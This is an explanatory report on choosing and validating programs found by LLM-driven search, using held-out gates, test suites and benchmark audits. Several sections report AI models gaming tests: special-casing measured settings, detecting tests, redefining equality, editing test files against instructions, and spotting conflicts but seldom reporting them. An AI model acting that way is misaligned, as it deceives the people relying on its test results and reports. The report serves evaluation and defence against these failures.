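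In the second campaign, the researchers let the search change the whole ranking program, including its input features and how it combined models. Before spending money on an LLM, they built one improved program by hand and required its gain to be more than 2.5 times the noise. It gained 0.013 and passed. They then ran the search three times for 50 iterations, and each run cost about $10.

| Program | Selection fold | Held-out data |
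|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.4218 | 0.4222 |
| Tuned standard model | 0.4330 | 0.4296 |
| Winner of run 1 | 0.4356 | 0.4316 |
| Winner of run 2 | 0.4359 | 0.4322 |
| Winner of run 3 | 0.4398 | 0.4352 |

About 70% of the gains remained, and all five programs kept their order. The best winner led the tuned model by 0.0057 (95% interval 0.0041 to 0.0073). Patel and Patel conclude that a search is worthwhile only if it can find improvements larger than the noise. Their evidence comes from one data set and two kinds of search, so the factor of 2.5 is a reasonable starting point but not an established threshold.

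Their final comparison shows that unequal tuning can also lead to choosing the wrong program. With much more training data, the evolved program that won run 2 scored 0.4490, while the standard model scored 0.4349 with its old settings and 0.4544 after new tuning. With comparable settings, the evolved program scored 0.4619 and led again. The company should therefore tune every finalist equally before comparing them.

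### Choosing at the helpdesk

The company has kept 500 messages as its selection set, and it should choose a shortlist of programs before scoring any of them on those messages. If it looks at the results and then runs the search again to get improved versions, the selection set becomes part of the evaluator.

The shortlist should include different kinds of program as well as the top public scorers, which may all be versions of S and M. The company can reserve some places for programs that read only the text, or for the best program from each island.

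With 20 programs and 500 messages, the winner's score will still be slightly too high. If the programs were independent and all had a true accuracy of 0.80, the best would score about 0.83. So the company can use the selection set to choose a program, but it needs the private set to estimate that program's accuracy.

Small leads should count as ties. Suppose the top two programs give different answers on 30 of the 500 messages, and one is right on 18 of them while the second is right on the other 12. The lead is 1.2 points and its standard error is 1.1 points, so there is little reason to prefer either program based on the selection set. The company can then choose the program that is easier to check or that uses fewer doubtful fields.

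If all 500 messages come from the old export, S will still score highest. To choose between S, M and G, the company needs a small set of labeled messages that nobody sorted first. G's true lead over M on such messages is 5.4 points. If the ticket-number rule and G make their mistakes independently on unclear messages, G would score higher than M in about nine out of ten samples of 100 messages, and in almost every sample of 500.

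## Testing the winner where the shortcut fails

The company has chosen a program and needs to know whether it will work on messages that nobody has sorted. It can check this with a held-out gate, a pass-or-fail test on private data that the winner must pass before the company accepts it. The 500 private messages all come from the old export, so the gate also needs messages on which the shortcut fails. These must not include the unsorted messages that the company used to choose between S, M and G.

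### Building the gate

1. Name the properties that may change in deployment. The audit of the public data supplies some, such as ticket number and row order. The staff who answer the messages can add others, such as a new product or a second language.
2. Vary these properties. The company can collect messages with values that the public set lacks, or copy existing messages and change one property. At least one group of messages should come straight from the live system, where several properties change together.
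3. Fix the pass rule before anyone scores the winner. The company writes down the groups, the number of messages in each and the pass mark. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a bad result or to set the mark just below the winner's score.
4. Measure performance as well as correctness. S never crashes and always returns a valid label, so a test of whether the program works would pass it. The gate should measure accuracy and running time in each group, and compare them with those of a baseline such as the program that the search started from.

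Suppose the gate contains 100 urgent and 100 routine messages, all unsorted, and a program must label at least 85 of each correctly. If clear and unclear messages are equally common in both groups, and G is equally accurate in both, the expected results are as follows.

| Program | Urgent, of 100 | Routine, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 100 |
| M | 69 | 99 |
| G | 92 | 92 |
| Always "urgent" | 100 | 0 |

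G would pass about 99% of the time and M almost never. The test includes the routine group because a program that calls everything urgent would pass the other group. More groups would catch more faults, but each adds another chance of rejecting a good program. If G had a 2% chance of failing each of ten independent groups, it would fail at least one 18% of the time.

If the company uses the messages from a failed gate to improve the search, the next winner needs new ones.

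### How many messages the gate needs

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose staff will continue to sort 97.5% of messages before the program sees them. The shortcut then fails only on the urgent messages among the other 2.5%, which make up 1% of all messages. A random sample of n messages includes at least one of these with probability

1 − 0.99^n

For this to reach 0.95, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the company needs 299 messages. GOV.SI's *Statisticna tabela*, a Slovenian government table for detecting disease in animals, gives the same number for a very large population. It gives 149 if the disease affects 2% of animals and 59 if it affects 5%.

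However, a single message on which the shortcut fails is of little use, because S would label the other 298 correctly and reach any reasonable passing score. To collect 100 such messages at random, the company would have to label about 10,000. If it instead took messages before staff sorted them, about 40% would be urgent, so labeling 250 would yield about 100. The company could also give the urgent messages in its private set ordinary ticket numbers. This requires no new labels, but it tests only whether a program relies on the ticket number.

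Average accuracy on deliberately chosen messages does not estimate accuracy in deployment. S averages 50% on the 200 gate messages and G averages 92%. In deployment, with 97.5% of messages sorted first, S would label 99% correctly and G would still label 92% correctly.

*Active Testing* (2021) explains how to correct for this. A uniform random sample gives an unbiased estimate, while a deliberately chosen one is biased unless each item's weight reflects its chance of selection. In the simplest version, the company makes M independent draws from a pool of N messages and picks message i with probability q_i on each draw. If c_i is 1 when the program labels message i correctly and 0 otherwise, the estimated accuracy is

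(1/M) Σ c_i / (N q_i)

Suppose the pool has 10,000 messages, the shortcut fails on 100 of them, and the company takes half of its draws from those 100. Each draw from the 100 has a weight of 0.02, and each draw from the other 9,900 has a weight of 1.98. S gets the 100 wrong and the rest right, so its estimated accuracy is ½ × 1.98 = 0.99, which matches its accuracy on the full pool.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) shows the effect in experiments with 1,000 trials each. The plain average of the selected items was biased, but an estimate that used such weights had approximately zero bias. The correction works only if every message in the pool has a known chance of selection, so it can't cover messages the company invented.

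The company still has to decide which errors matter. Of 10,000 messages, S would mislabel 100, all of them urgent, while G would mislabel about 800, some urgent and some not. If it is unacceptable to miss every urgent message that nobody has sorted, the gate should reject S despite its better average.

### Gallego's kernel searches

The paper that contains the feedback bound also has the most detailed evidence on held-out gates. In August 2026, Gallego reported experiments that used LLMs to search for faster GPU kernels, then tested each winner on a setting that the search had never measured.

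The tasks came from two suites. Metal-Sci has ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating heat flow. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had introduced this suite and the gate three months earlier. Metal-ZK has twelve tasks from cryptography, many of them steps in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Little Metal code exists for these tasks, so an LLM is unlikely to have seen a ready-made solution in its training data.

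Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks separately. A run started from a correct but unoptimised program and usually lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

1. The LLM receives the task description, the best program so far, and detailed results for the previous attempt. It writes a new program.
2. The evaluator checks the program's output and times it on three settings, such as three grid sizes.
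3. For each setting, it divides the program's speed by the highest speed that the hardware allows, which gives f₁, f₂ and f₃. The score is (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3), or zero if any output is wrong.
4. The new program replaces the best one only if it scores higher.

After the last round, the evaluator ran the winner once on a fourth, hidden setting, such as another size, a different kind of arithmetic or unevenly distributed data. Nobody asked the LLMs to exploit the evaluator, and the task descriptions required programs to work for any setting.

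Gallego completed 65 runs. In 53 of them, the winner was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. Sixteen of these 53 wins (30%) failed to transfer, meaning that the winner was not at least 5% faster on the hidden setting or gave wrong output there. These failures were 9 of 32 wins in Metal-ZK and 7 of 21 in Metal-Sci. On the hidden setting, ten of the 16 programs were slower than the ones they replaced, two gave wrong output, and four ran at about the old speed.

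The ranking of the programs changed too. On a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, GPT-5.5 had the best measured result at 2.95 times the starting speed, followed by Gemini at 1.19 and Opus at 1.03. On the hidden setting, a larger cube of data, Gemini's program ran at 1.20 times the starting speed, Opus's at 1.12 and GPT-5.5's at 0.23.

### Why the wins failed

Gallego sorted the failures by cause. The table also includes four programs that passed the gate only after the task description revealed the hidden setting. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed.

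| Cause | Wins | Example | Measured | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured settings | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Error in code the search never ran | 2 | Table lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Method suited to the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |
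| Hidden setting disclosed | 4, all passed | Hashing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |

Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies tables of numbers together. All three measured settings had two tables, while the hidden setting had three and used different arithmetic. In round 4, Opus wrote a fast method for two tables, which it described as the benchmark case, and left a general method for any other number. Improving the general method couldn't raise the score because the evaluator never ran it. On the hidden setting, the program was correct but 10% slower than the starting program. Like a ticket number beginning with 9, having two tables was a feature that held throughout the public data but wasn't guaranteed elsewhere.

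A program can depend on the measured settings without checking for them. In another cryptographic task, Opus sped up a multiplication routine by giving each GPU thread a small table. The measured settings used the routine three times per thread, and the program ran 2.10 times faster than at the start. The hidden setting used it 15 times, which used up the GPU's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 times that of the starting program. In ten rounds, Opus never mentioned the hidden setting's kind of arithmetic in its reasoning.

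The table-lookup failure came from a wrong constant. Gemini wrote code for two number systems, but the search measured only one. A constant in the code for the other was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. The error didn't affect the score during the search, but the program gave wrong output as soon as the gate ran that code. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant on the same task, and its program was 46.0 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings and 27.2 times as fast on the hidden one.

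In the bucket task, the program adds points to many running totals, called buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly across buckets, and Gemini chose a method that works well in that case. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so most of the GPU had to wait for it. Opus had the same problem with a different method, and its speedup fell from 8.36 times to 1.18. Its program still passed, so the count of 16 failures doesn't include it, even though it lost nearly all of its advantage.

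Two of the failures were harmless because a better program could not have shown a gain in either test. Gemini's transform was faster on small inputs, where calculation takes most of the time. On the large hidden input, memory speed limited performance, and the starting program had already reached that limit. Opus's wave simulation failed for the same reason.

### The wins that transferred

The other 37 wins passed the gate, some of them after a large change of setting. For a task on elliptic curves, Opus wrote a program that reads every property of the curve from its input. It ran 2.70 times as fast as the starting program on the measured curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one. Other gains shrank but were still useful. On the table-lookup task, Opus's program was 44.0 times as fast on the measured settings and 4.80 times as fast on the hidden setting.

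The 37 wins that transferred include the four passes in the last row of the table. Three Metal-ZK task descriptions named the hidden setting by mistake, and in four runs the LLM wrote dedicated code for it. These passes show that the LLM used the description, but not that its program would work on other settings. Excluding them, 33 wins transferred.

To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego then ran each LLM twice more on each of the three affected tasks, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from everything the LLM could read. With the original description, four of the nine winners contained dedicated code for the hidden setting. None of those four cases recurred with the edited description, although GPT-5.5 included the hidden hash length in another program. That length is a published standard, so the LLM could have guessed it. The program handled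 every length equally well and passed.

Removing the disclosure did not lower the overall pass rate, which was seven of nine with it and eight of nine without it. Gallego highlights the Kyber task, part of an encryption scheme, where GPT-5.5 passed at 2.31 times the starting speed with the disclosure and fell to 0.68 times without it. But all three LLMs' results on this task vary widely.

| Speed on the hidden Kyber setting | Main study, disclosed | New run, disclosed | New run, removed |
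|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Opus and Gemini did better without the disclosure, and both did much worse in their second disclosed run than in their first. With only one run per cell, GPT-5.5's drop could be ordinary variation. The disappearance of the dedicated code is better evidence because it happened in all four cases and follows directly from removing the information.

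### How far the results can be trusted

The failure rate is uncertain. Each LLM had only one run per task in the main study, and even if the 53 wins were independent, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. All the programs ran on one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and both suites contain only GPU kernels. Gallego is the sole author of both papers and presents the results as evidence that such failures happen and of how they happen, not as a comparison of the three LLMs.

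That caution is justified. All six of Gemini's wins in Metal-Sci transferred, and Metal-Sci called Gemini the most robust of the three. In Metal-ZK, four of its wins failed to transfer, including the one with the wrong constant.

Gallego also repeated three of Opus's Metal-ZK runs. The hash-chain run produced almost the same harmless program as before. Sumcheck failed again, at 0.89 times the starting speed, but for a different reason: the new program handled any number of tables well and was slow only in the arithmetic that the search had not measured. The multiplication run produced no win. The specific fault therefore depends partly on chance, but poor performance in unmeasured settings recurred in the one run that could show it.

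Timing noise may explain some of the smaller failures. Gallego found that speeds on hidden settings could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and what was already in its memory cache. The Metal-Sci study therefore timed the starting programs and the winners in one session, but some noise remained. On the heat-flow task, Opus and GPT-5.5 never improved on the starting program, so the "winner" was the starting program itself. Compared with itself on the hidden settings, it still measured 0.86 and 0.82 times as fast. Two of the 16 failures, at 0.88 and 0.94 on a simulation of magnets, are within this range. Noise of this size can't explain the Fourier transform's 0.23 or the two programs with wrong output. It is also a less likely explanation in Metal-ZK, where repeated scores for three of the starting programs varied by less than 1%.

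Claude Fable 5, an LLM from the same family as one of the models under test, assigned the causes. It had to support each decision with specific code or measurements, which Gallego has published. A second LLM, which didn't see the first one's answers, agreed on the cause for 15 of 21 programs, and for 18 of 21 on whether the failure was harmless. The breakdown by cause is therefore less certain than the number of failures.

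### Rules for a gate

Gallego draws six rules from the failures.

1. Check the task description for hidden settings. Three of the twelve Metal-ZK descriptions disclosed theirs, and at least one LLM made use of each disclosure.
2. Avoid settings that an LLM can guess. Only a few values are in common use for some cryptographic settings, so a program can have dedicated code for all of them. If the company instead draws a size at random from 100,000 possible values, a program with special code for 100 of them has a 0.1% chance of matching it. Two of the hidden grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed tuned programs because they are not powers of two.
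3. Do not rely on written rules against tuning to the test.
4. Search the code for special cases, but do not stop there. A simple text search would have found every program that checks for particular settings. It would have missed the multiplication routine and the wrong constant.
5. Measure performance on the hidden setting. Of the nine programs tuned to the measured settings, eight gave correct output but were slower than the starting program. A gate that checked only correctness would have passed them.
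6. Report the cause of each failure as well as the rate. Without the two harmless failures, 14 of the 53 wins failed because of something in the program. Adding the four disclosed passes makes 18, or 34%, although some of those four programs might have passed without the disclosure.

Under the second rule, new messages from the live system are a better test for the helpdesk than a short list of invented formats. Unusual settings do not protect against a program like the one for even bucket traffic, because it fits a general pattern in the data rather than checking for particular values, and only data with a different pattern will expose it.

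The third rule seems to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues. In their experiment, an explicit ban on using the public labels cut improper use from 12 of 12 runs to 1 of 12. The sumcheck description also banned writing the settings into the program as fixed constants. Opus's program complied with the wording of this ban by reading the number of tables from its input, but it used a fast method only when that number was two.

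The ban on copying labels or training on them covers a specific action, so an LLM that avoids that action also fulfills the ban's purpose. Gallego's ban was meant to make the program work well on every setting, but it covered only one way of writing the program. Writing a special method for a common case is normal engineering, and an LLM can do it without breaking any rule. The harm came from neglecting the other cases, which a ban on particular code does not prevent.

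An instruction influences what the LLM proposes, but the search keeps whichever permitted program scores highest on the measured settings. An instruction about special cases would not have stopped the faulty multiplication routine, because the routine has no special cases.

Neither study settles how well instructions work in general. Chen and colleagues' test was small, and Gallego did not compare runs with and without the ban. No kernel description directly prohibited special treatment of the measured settings. The company can reasonably use its prompt to ban the use of labels, but it still needs the gate to test whether the program works on unsorted messages.

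### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's documentation for AlphaEvolve also recommends testing winners on held-out data after the experiment. *Reward hacking prevention*, a page on ways a search can raise its score without producing a better program, recommends this check and fixed random seeds to guard against weaknesses in the evaluator, such as leaked test data. It also advises users to keep the scoring code in a file the LLM can't see, run each program twice on the same input, and suspect any program that finishes within microseconds.

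Fixed seeds make comparisons fair, but they also let the search fit one set of inputs. A company that generates its test data should therefore use new seeds for the gate, and also change the generator's settings if they may differ in deployment.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* calls for strictly separating training and validation data when a candidate program trains a model, then checking the winners again on the held-out set. It also suggests using an easy measurement to guide the search and a more laborious one to confirm the winners. For the helpdesk, the easy measurement is accuracy on the old export, and the laborious one is accuracy on live messages that staff have to label by hand.

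The guidance is less consistent on how to score programs that give wrong results. *Quantify the optimization target* says that a wrong program should get a failing score however fast it is, and calls this the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8 and the search can build on it. The two recommendations are compatible if partial credit applies only during the search and the gate requires the winner to pass every essential test.

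*Evaluator implementation patterns* also lists validation on separate data as one of the evaluator's tests. Those scores guide the search, so the winner still needs to be tested on other data afterwards.

None of these pages specifies how many held-out items to use, which properties to vary or what counts as a pass. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices*, which sets out a five-step workflow for new users, does not mention a held-out check. It tells users to wait until the search has converged, then put the best program, which at the helpdesk would be S, directly into their system.

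## When the evaluator is a test suite

The same problem arises when a search writes or repairs code. The public set is usually a test suite, a list of inputs with the correct output for each. These visible tests guide the search, and hidden tests are the private set. There may be fewer than ten visible tests, and a program normally has to pass all of them to count as correct, so right and wrong programs often tie at the top score.

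### The leap-year example

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year such as 1900 must also be divisible by 400. The visible tests use 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that implements the full rule passes all four, but so does one that only checks divisibility by 4. The second program is shorter, so a search that breaks ties by picking the shorter program keeps the wrong one.

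The full rule returns false for 1900 and 2100, while the short rule returns true. Both rules return true for 2000, so testing that year does not distinguish them, although it is also a century year.

The rules disagree on three years in every 400, or 0.75%. A tester would need to pick 398 years at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. If all the years came from 1901 to 2099, no number of tests would reveal the difference, because the rules agree on every year in that period. Hidden tests from the same period would have the same gap, just as the private messages from the old export have the same ticket numbers. Whether the gap matters depends on how the program is used. The short rule is fine for a program that only handles birthdays of living people born after 1900, but not for one that calculates when a 99-year lease ends.

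Unlike the helpdesk, a programmer does not have to collect and label new data, because the written rule already gives the right answer for 1900. The main difficulty is thinking to test that year.

### Repairs that pass the given tests

Researchers first studied this problem closely in automated program repair, where a tool edits faulty code until it passes the tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two such tools on 998 faulty versions of six small C assignments from an introductory university course. One, GenProg, uses genetic programming, and the other, TrpAutoRepair, tries random single edits.

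Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. Smith and colleagues let the repair tools use the instructor's tests, then ran the repaired programs on the other suite. Each tool repaired a little under 60% of the 778 versions that failed an instructor's test. The median repair passed all the tests it was built on but only 75.0% of the held-out tests.

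Programs that already passed most of their tests gained little, because the tools were about as likely to break something as to fix it. The tools produced better repairs when they had more tests. Removing unnecessary edits from a repair did not reduce overfitting. When the students fixed their own programs, they overfitted about as much as the tools did.

The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the results may not apply to larger programs. Other studies also found high rates of overfitting. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one in which 73% to 81% of repairs overfitted, on two sets of bugs that included these assignments, and another in which the rate was 92% to 98% for three tools. These are percentages of repairs, so they are not comparable with the 75.0%, which is a percentage of tests.

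### Larger suites and different rankings

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in HumanEval, a popular set of 164 small Python tasks for testing LLMs. In one task, a program must return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve the order, but it still passed every test. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks each LLM solved when it wrote one program per task.

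| LLM | Original tests | Enlarged suites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |

WizardCoder tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and beat it by only two tasks on the enlarged suites. Phind went from three tasks behind ChatGPT to six ahead. In the paper's other measurement, which averages results over many randomly sampled programs per task, Phind beat ChatGPT and ChatGPT beat WizardCoder on both the original and enlarged suites. The evidence that the original tests accepted wrong programs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misranked these LLMs.

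### Trying again until the tests pass

A simple way to use visible tests is to ask an LLM for programs until one passes. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct and probability f of being wrong but passing anyway. If correct programs always pass, the accepted program is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With p = 0.20 and f = 0.05, the accepted program is correct 80% of the time however long the search runs, so an LLM that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt does better.

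Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit by accepting programs that passed the original HumanEval tests and then checking them on the enlarged suites. The accepted programs from weaker LLMs were wrong more often. Many weak LLMs could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. For example, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

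More attempts can make the results worse. An LLM solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong but accepted program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four LLMs they compared, even if attempts cost nothing. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose sharply with more attempts for some LLMs and slowly for others, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

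*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to contradict this finding, since it reports that wrong outputs from stronger LLMs pass fixed checks more often. The two findings can both be true if they describe different rates. Suppose a weak LLM writes 30 correct programs out of 100, and 14 of its 70 wrong ones pass. A strong LLM writes 90 correct programs out of 100, and 4 of its 10 wrong ones pass. The strong LLM's wrong programs pass more often (40% versus 20%), but only 4% of its accepted programs are wrong, versus 32% for the weak LLM. A team that switches to a new LLM should therefore measure again how many wrong programs pass its tests, as the paper also recommends.

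### Selecting a repair and refining it

A search can use visible tests to select among finished programs, or an LLM can use them to revise a program. Selection can accept a wrong program but doesn't change it. An LLM revising a program changes it in response to the tests, so it can also add code whose only purpose is to pass them.

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) measured both on 449 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. For each problem, an LLM system called Agentless proposed a repair, and another called e-Otter++ wrote one visible test from the issue description. The project's own tests remained hidden. If the repair failed the visible test, an LLM that could see both could revise either one, for up to 15 rounds.

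| LLM | Stage | Passed visible test | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall rate rose by only three or four points because refinement added few repairs. For Claude, it added 22, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 21.8% of the repairs that passed on the first attempt. Refinement may not account for the whole difference, since it was used only on problems where the first attempt had failed, and these were probably harder.

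In one refined repair, for an issue where double quotes turned into single quotes, the LLM added three text replacements that did little more than satisfy the visible test. In other cases, the LLM accessed private parts of the code to pass the tests, which created a security risk.

Refinement still helped slightly overall. Ahmed and Shinnar report that it let Claude solve a net four more problems, after subtracting one that the original repair had already solved and two that refinement broke. But in Smith and colleagues' experiment, repair often made nearly correct programs worse.

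Withholding the visible test during refinement did not clearly solve the problem. Without access to the test or any details of the failure, Claude produced 14 repairs that passed the visible test, but 8 of these failed the hidden tests. GPT-4o produced 16 such repairs, and 11 failed the hidden tests. These groups are too small to show whether the failure rate changed.

### Tests that contradict the task

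It is often hard to tell whether a program that fails hidden tests has fitted the visible ones or contains an ordinary mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making some tests wrong on purpose. In the leap-year example, this could mean changing the expected result for 2023 to true. A program could then pass only by breaking the written rule.

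Zhong and colleagues altered 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The one-off version changes a single expected result, and the conflicting version adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench problems, they confirmed that the project's own fix failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their prompt included instructions not to change them and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

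GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. Some of their programs detected the test and returned the expected answer, some counted how many times the test had called them, and some redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

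These rates show what a search may do when a test is faulty. If one visible test is wrong, every program with a perfect score contains an exception for it, and the search will rank such a program above a correct one. The rates do not measure how often agents fit the tests on ordinary tasks, where a correct program can also pass.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to lower the rates.

- On the conflicting puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.
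- Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary problems. Making the tests read-only restored most of that loss and prevented edits, but programs could still recognise particular tests.
- Letting the agent flag a problem for a person and stop cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

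Newer LLMs differ just as widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested LLMs on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. Each LLM made 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never wrote code to fit the wrong test or edited the test file. GPT-5.6 Sol did one or the other in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly reported it only 27% of the time.

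The prompt may explain much of this. It told the LLM to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and it did not say which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence that gave the description priority, none of 280 attempts across seven LLMs fitted the wrong test. The tasks were short functions, like the LiveCodeBench puzzles, where strict instructions also had a large effect. The smaller effect on SWE-bench suggests that one sentence may not be enough for repairs in a large project.

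### Tests that reject correct programs

Real test suites also contain tests that contradict or go beyond the task description, so a correct program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. For example, a hidden leap-year test might require an error message for negative years, which the description never mentions. A program that implements the full leap-year rule would fail this test even though it uses no shortcut.

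OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4%). The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so this rate does not apply to the whole set.

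In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one pylint problem import a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One sympy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

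This affects the results of Ahmed and Shinnar, whose 449 problems come from the same 500. Only 51 problems are missing from their set, so it must include at least 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of the 50 repairs they counted as overfitted may therefore be correct.

Faulty hidden tests can also favour an LLM that has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An LLM without this memory could write an equally good repair but rank lower.

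OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers working separately found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and others were weak enough for an incomplete solution to pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

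The best reported pass rate on these tasks was 80.3%. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks making up 8% to 14% of the set. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memorization could all contribute to those passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

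### How better tests work

Hidden tests catch a program that has memorised the visible ones, but they do not fill gaps in the kinds of input tested.

Generated inputs can fill such gaps if a trusted reference program supplies the right outputs. EvalPlus does this in four steps.

1. ChatGPT reads the reference program and some existing tests, then proposes about 30 difficult inputs.
2. Simple edits turn these into about 1,000 more. An edit might add 1 to a number or repeat an item in a list.
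3. For about half the tasks, hand-written checks remove inputs that the task does not allow.
4. EvalPlus runs the reference and the candidate program on every remaining input and reports any difference.

The first step matters for rare cases. If each edit changed a number by 1, it would take 76 edits in the same direction to get from 2024 to 2100. An LLM that reads the reference can find the exception for century years and propose 2100 directly.

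The reference program must be correct. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999. The method suits searches for a faster version of an existing program, such as a GPU kernel, because the existing program can serve as the reference.

Repair is harder because there is no correct program yet, and the faulty program can supply expected outputs only for behaviour that the bug does not affect. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried generated tests on 224 Java bugs and found that they often changed the repair but did not make incorrect repairs correct. A revised version, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), again reports deep limitations. Smith and colleagues also found that repairs based on KLEE's generated tests did worse on held-out tests than repairs based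 on the instructor's tests. Another approach is to detect overfitted repairs afterwards, but *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies often tested detectors on unrealistic mixtures of good and bad repairs.

Checking a property that must hold for every input doesn't require a reference program. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The short rule gives 100, so this check catches the error even if nobody thinks to test 1900. The pattern of leap years also repeats every 400 years, but checking for this would not catch the error, because the short rule's pattern does too. Property checks work best alongside ordinary tests. A program that mistakenly applies the full rule to the following year would pass both property checks but fail the test for 2024.

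A tester can also target the differences between the programs that survive the search. Suppose one survivor uses the full leap-year rule and another uses the short rule, which checks only whether the year is divisible by four. The tester runs both on every year from 1600 to 2400 and finds that they disagree on only six. Looking up the right answer for one of those six is enough to reject the short rule, whereas random testing would need to check hundreds of years.

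In a related EvalPlus experiment, Liu and colleagues looked for a small set of tests almost as strict as the full suite. They compared tests that run every branch of the code, tests that catch mutants (copies of the reference with one deliberate error) and tests that catch wrong programs written by other LLMs. Each set also included the original tests.

| Tests | Average tests per task | GPT-4 score | ChatGPT score |
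|---|---|---|---|
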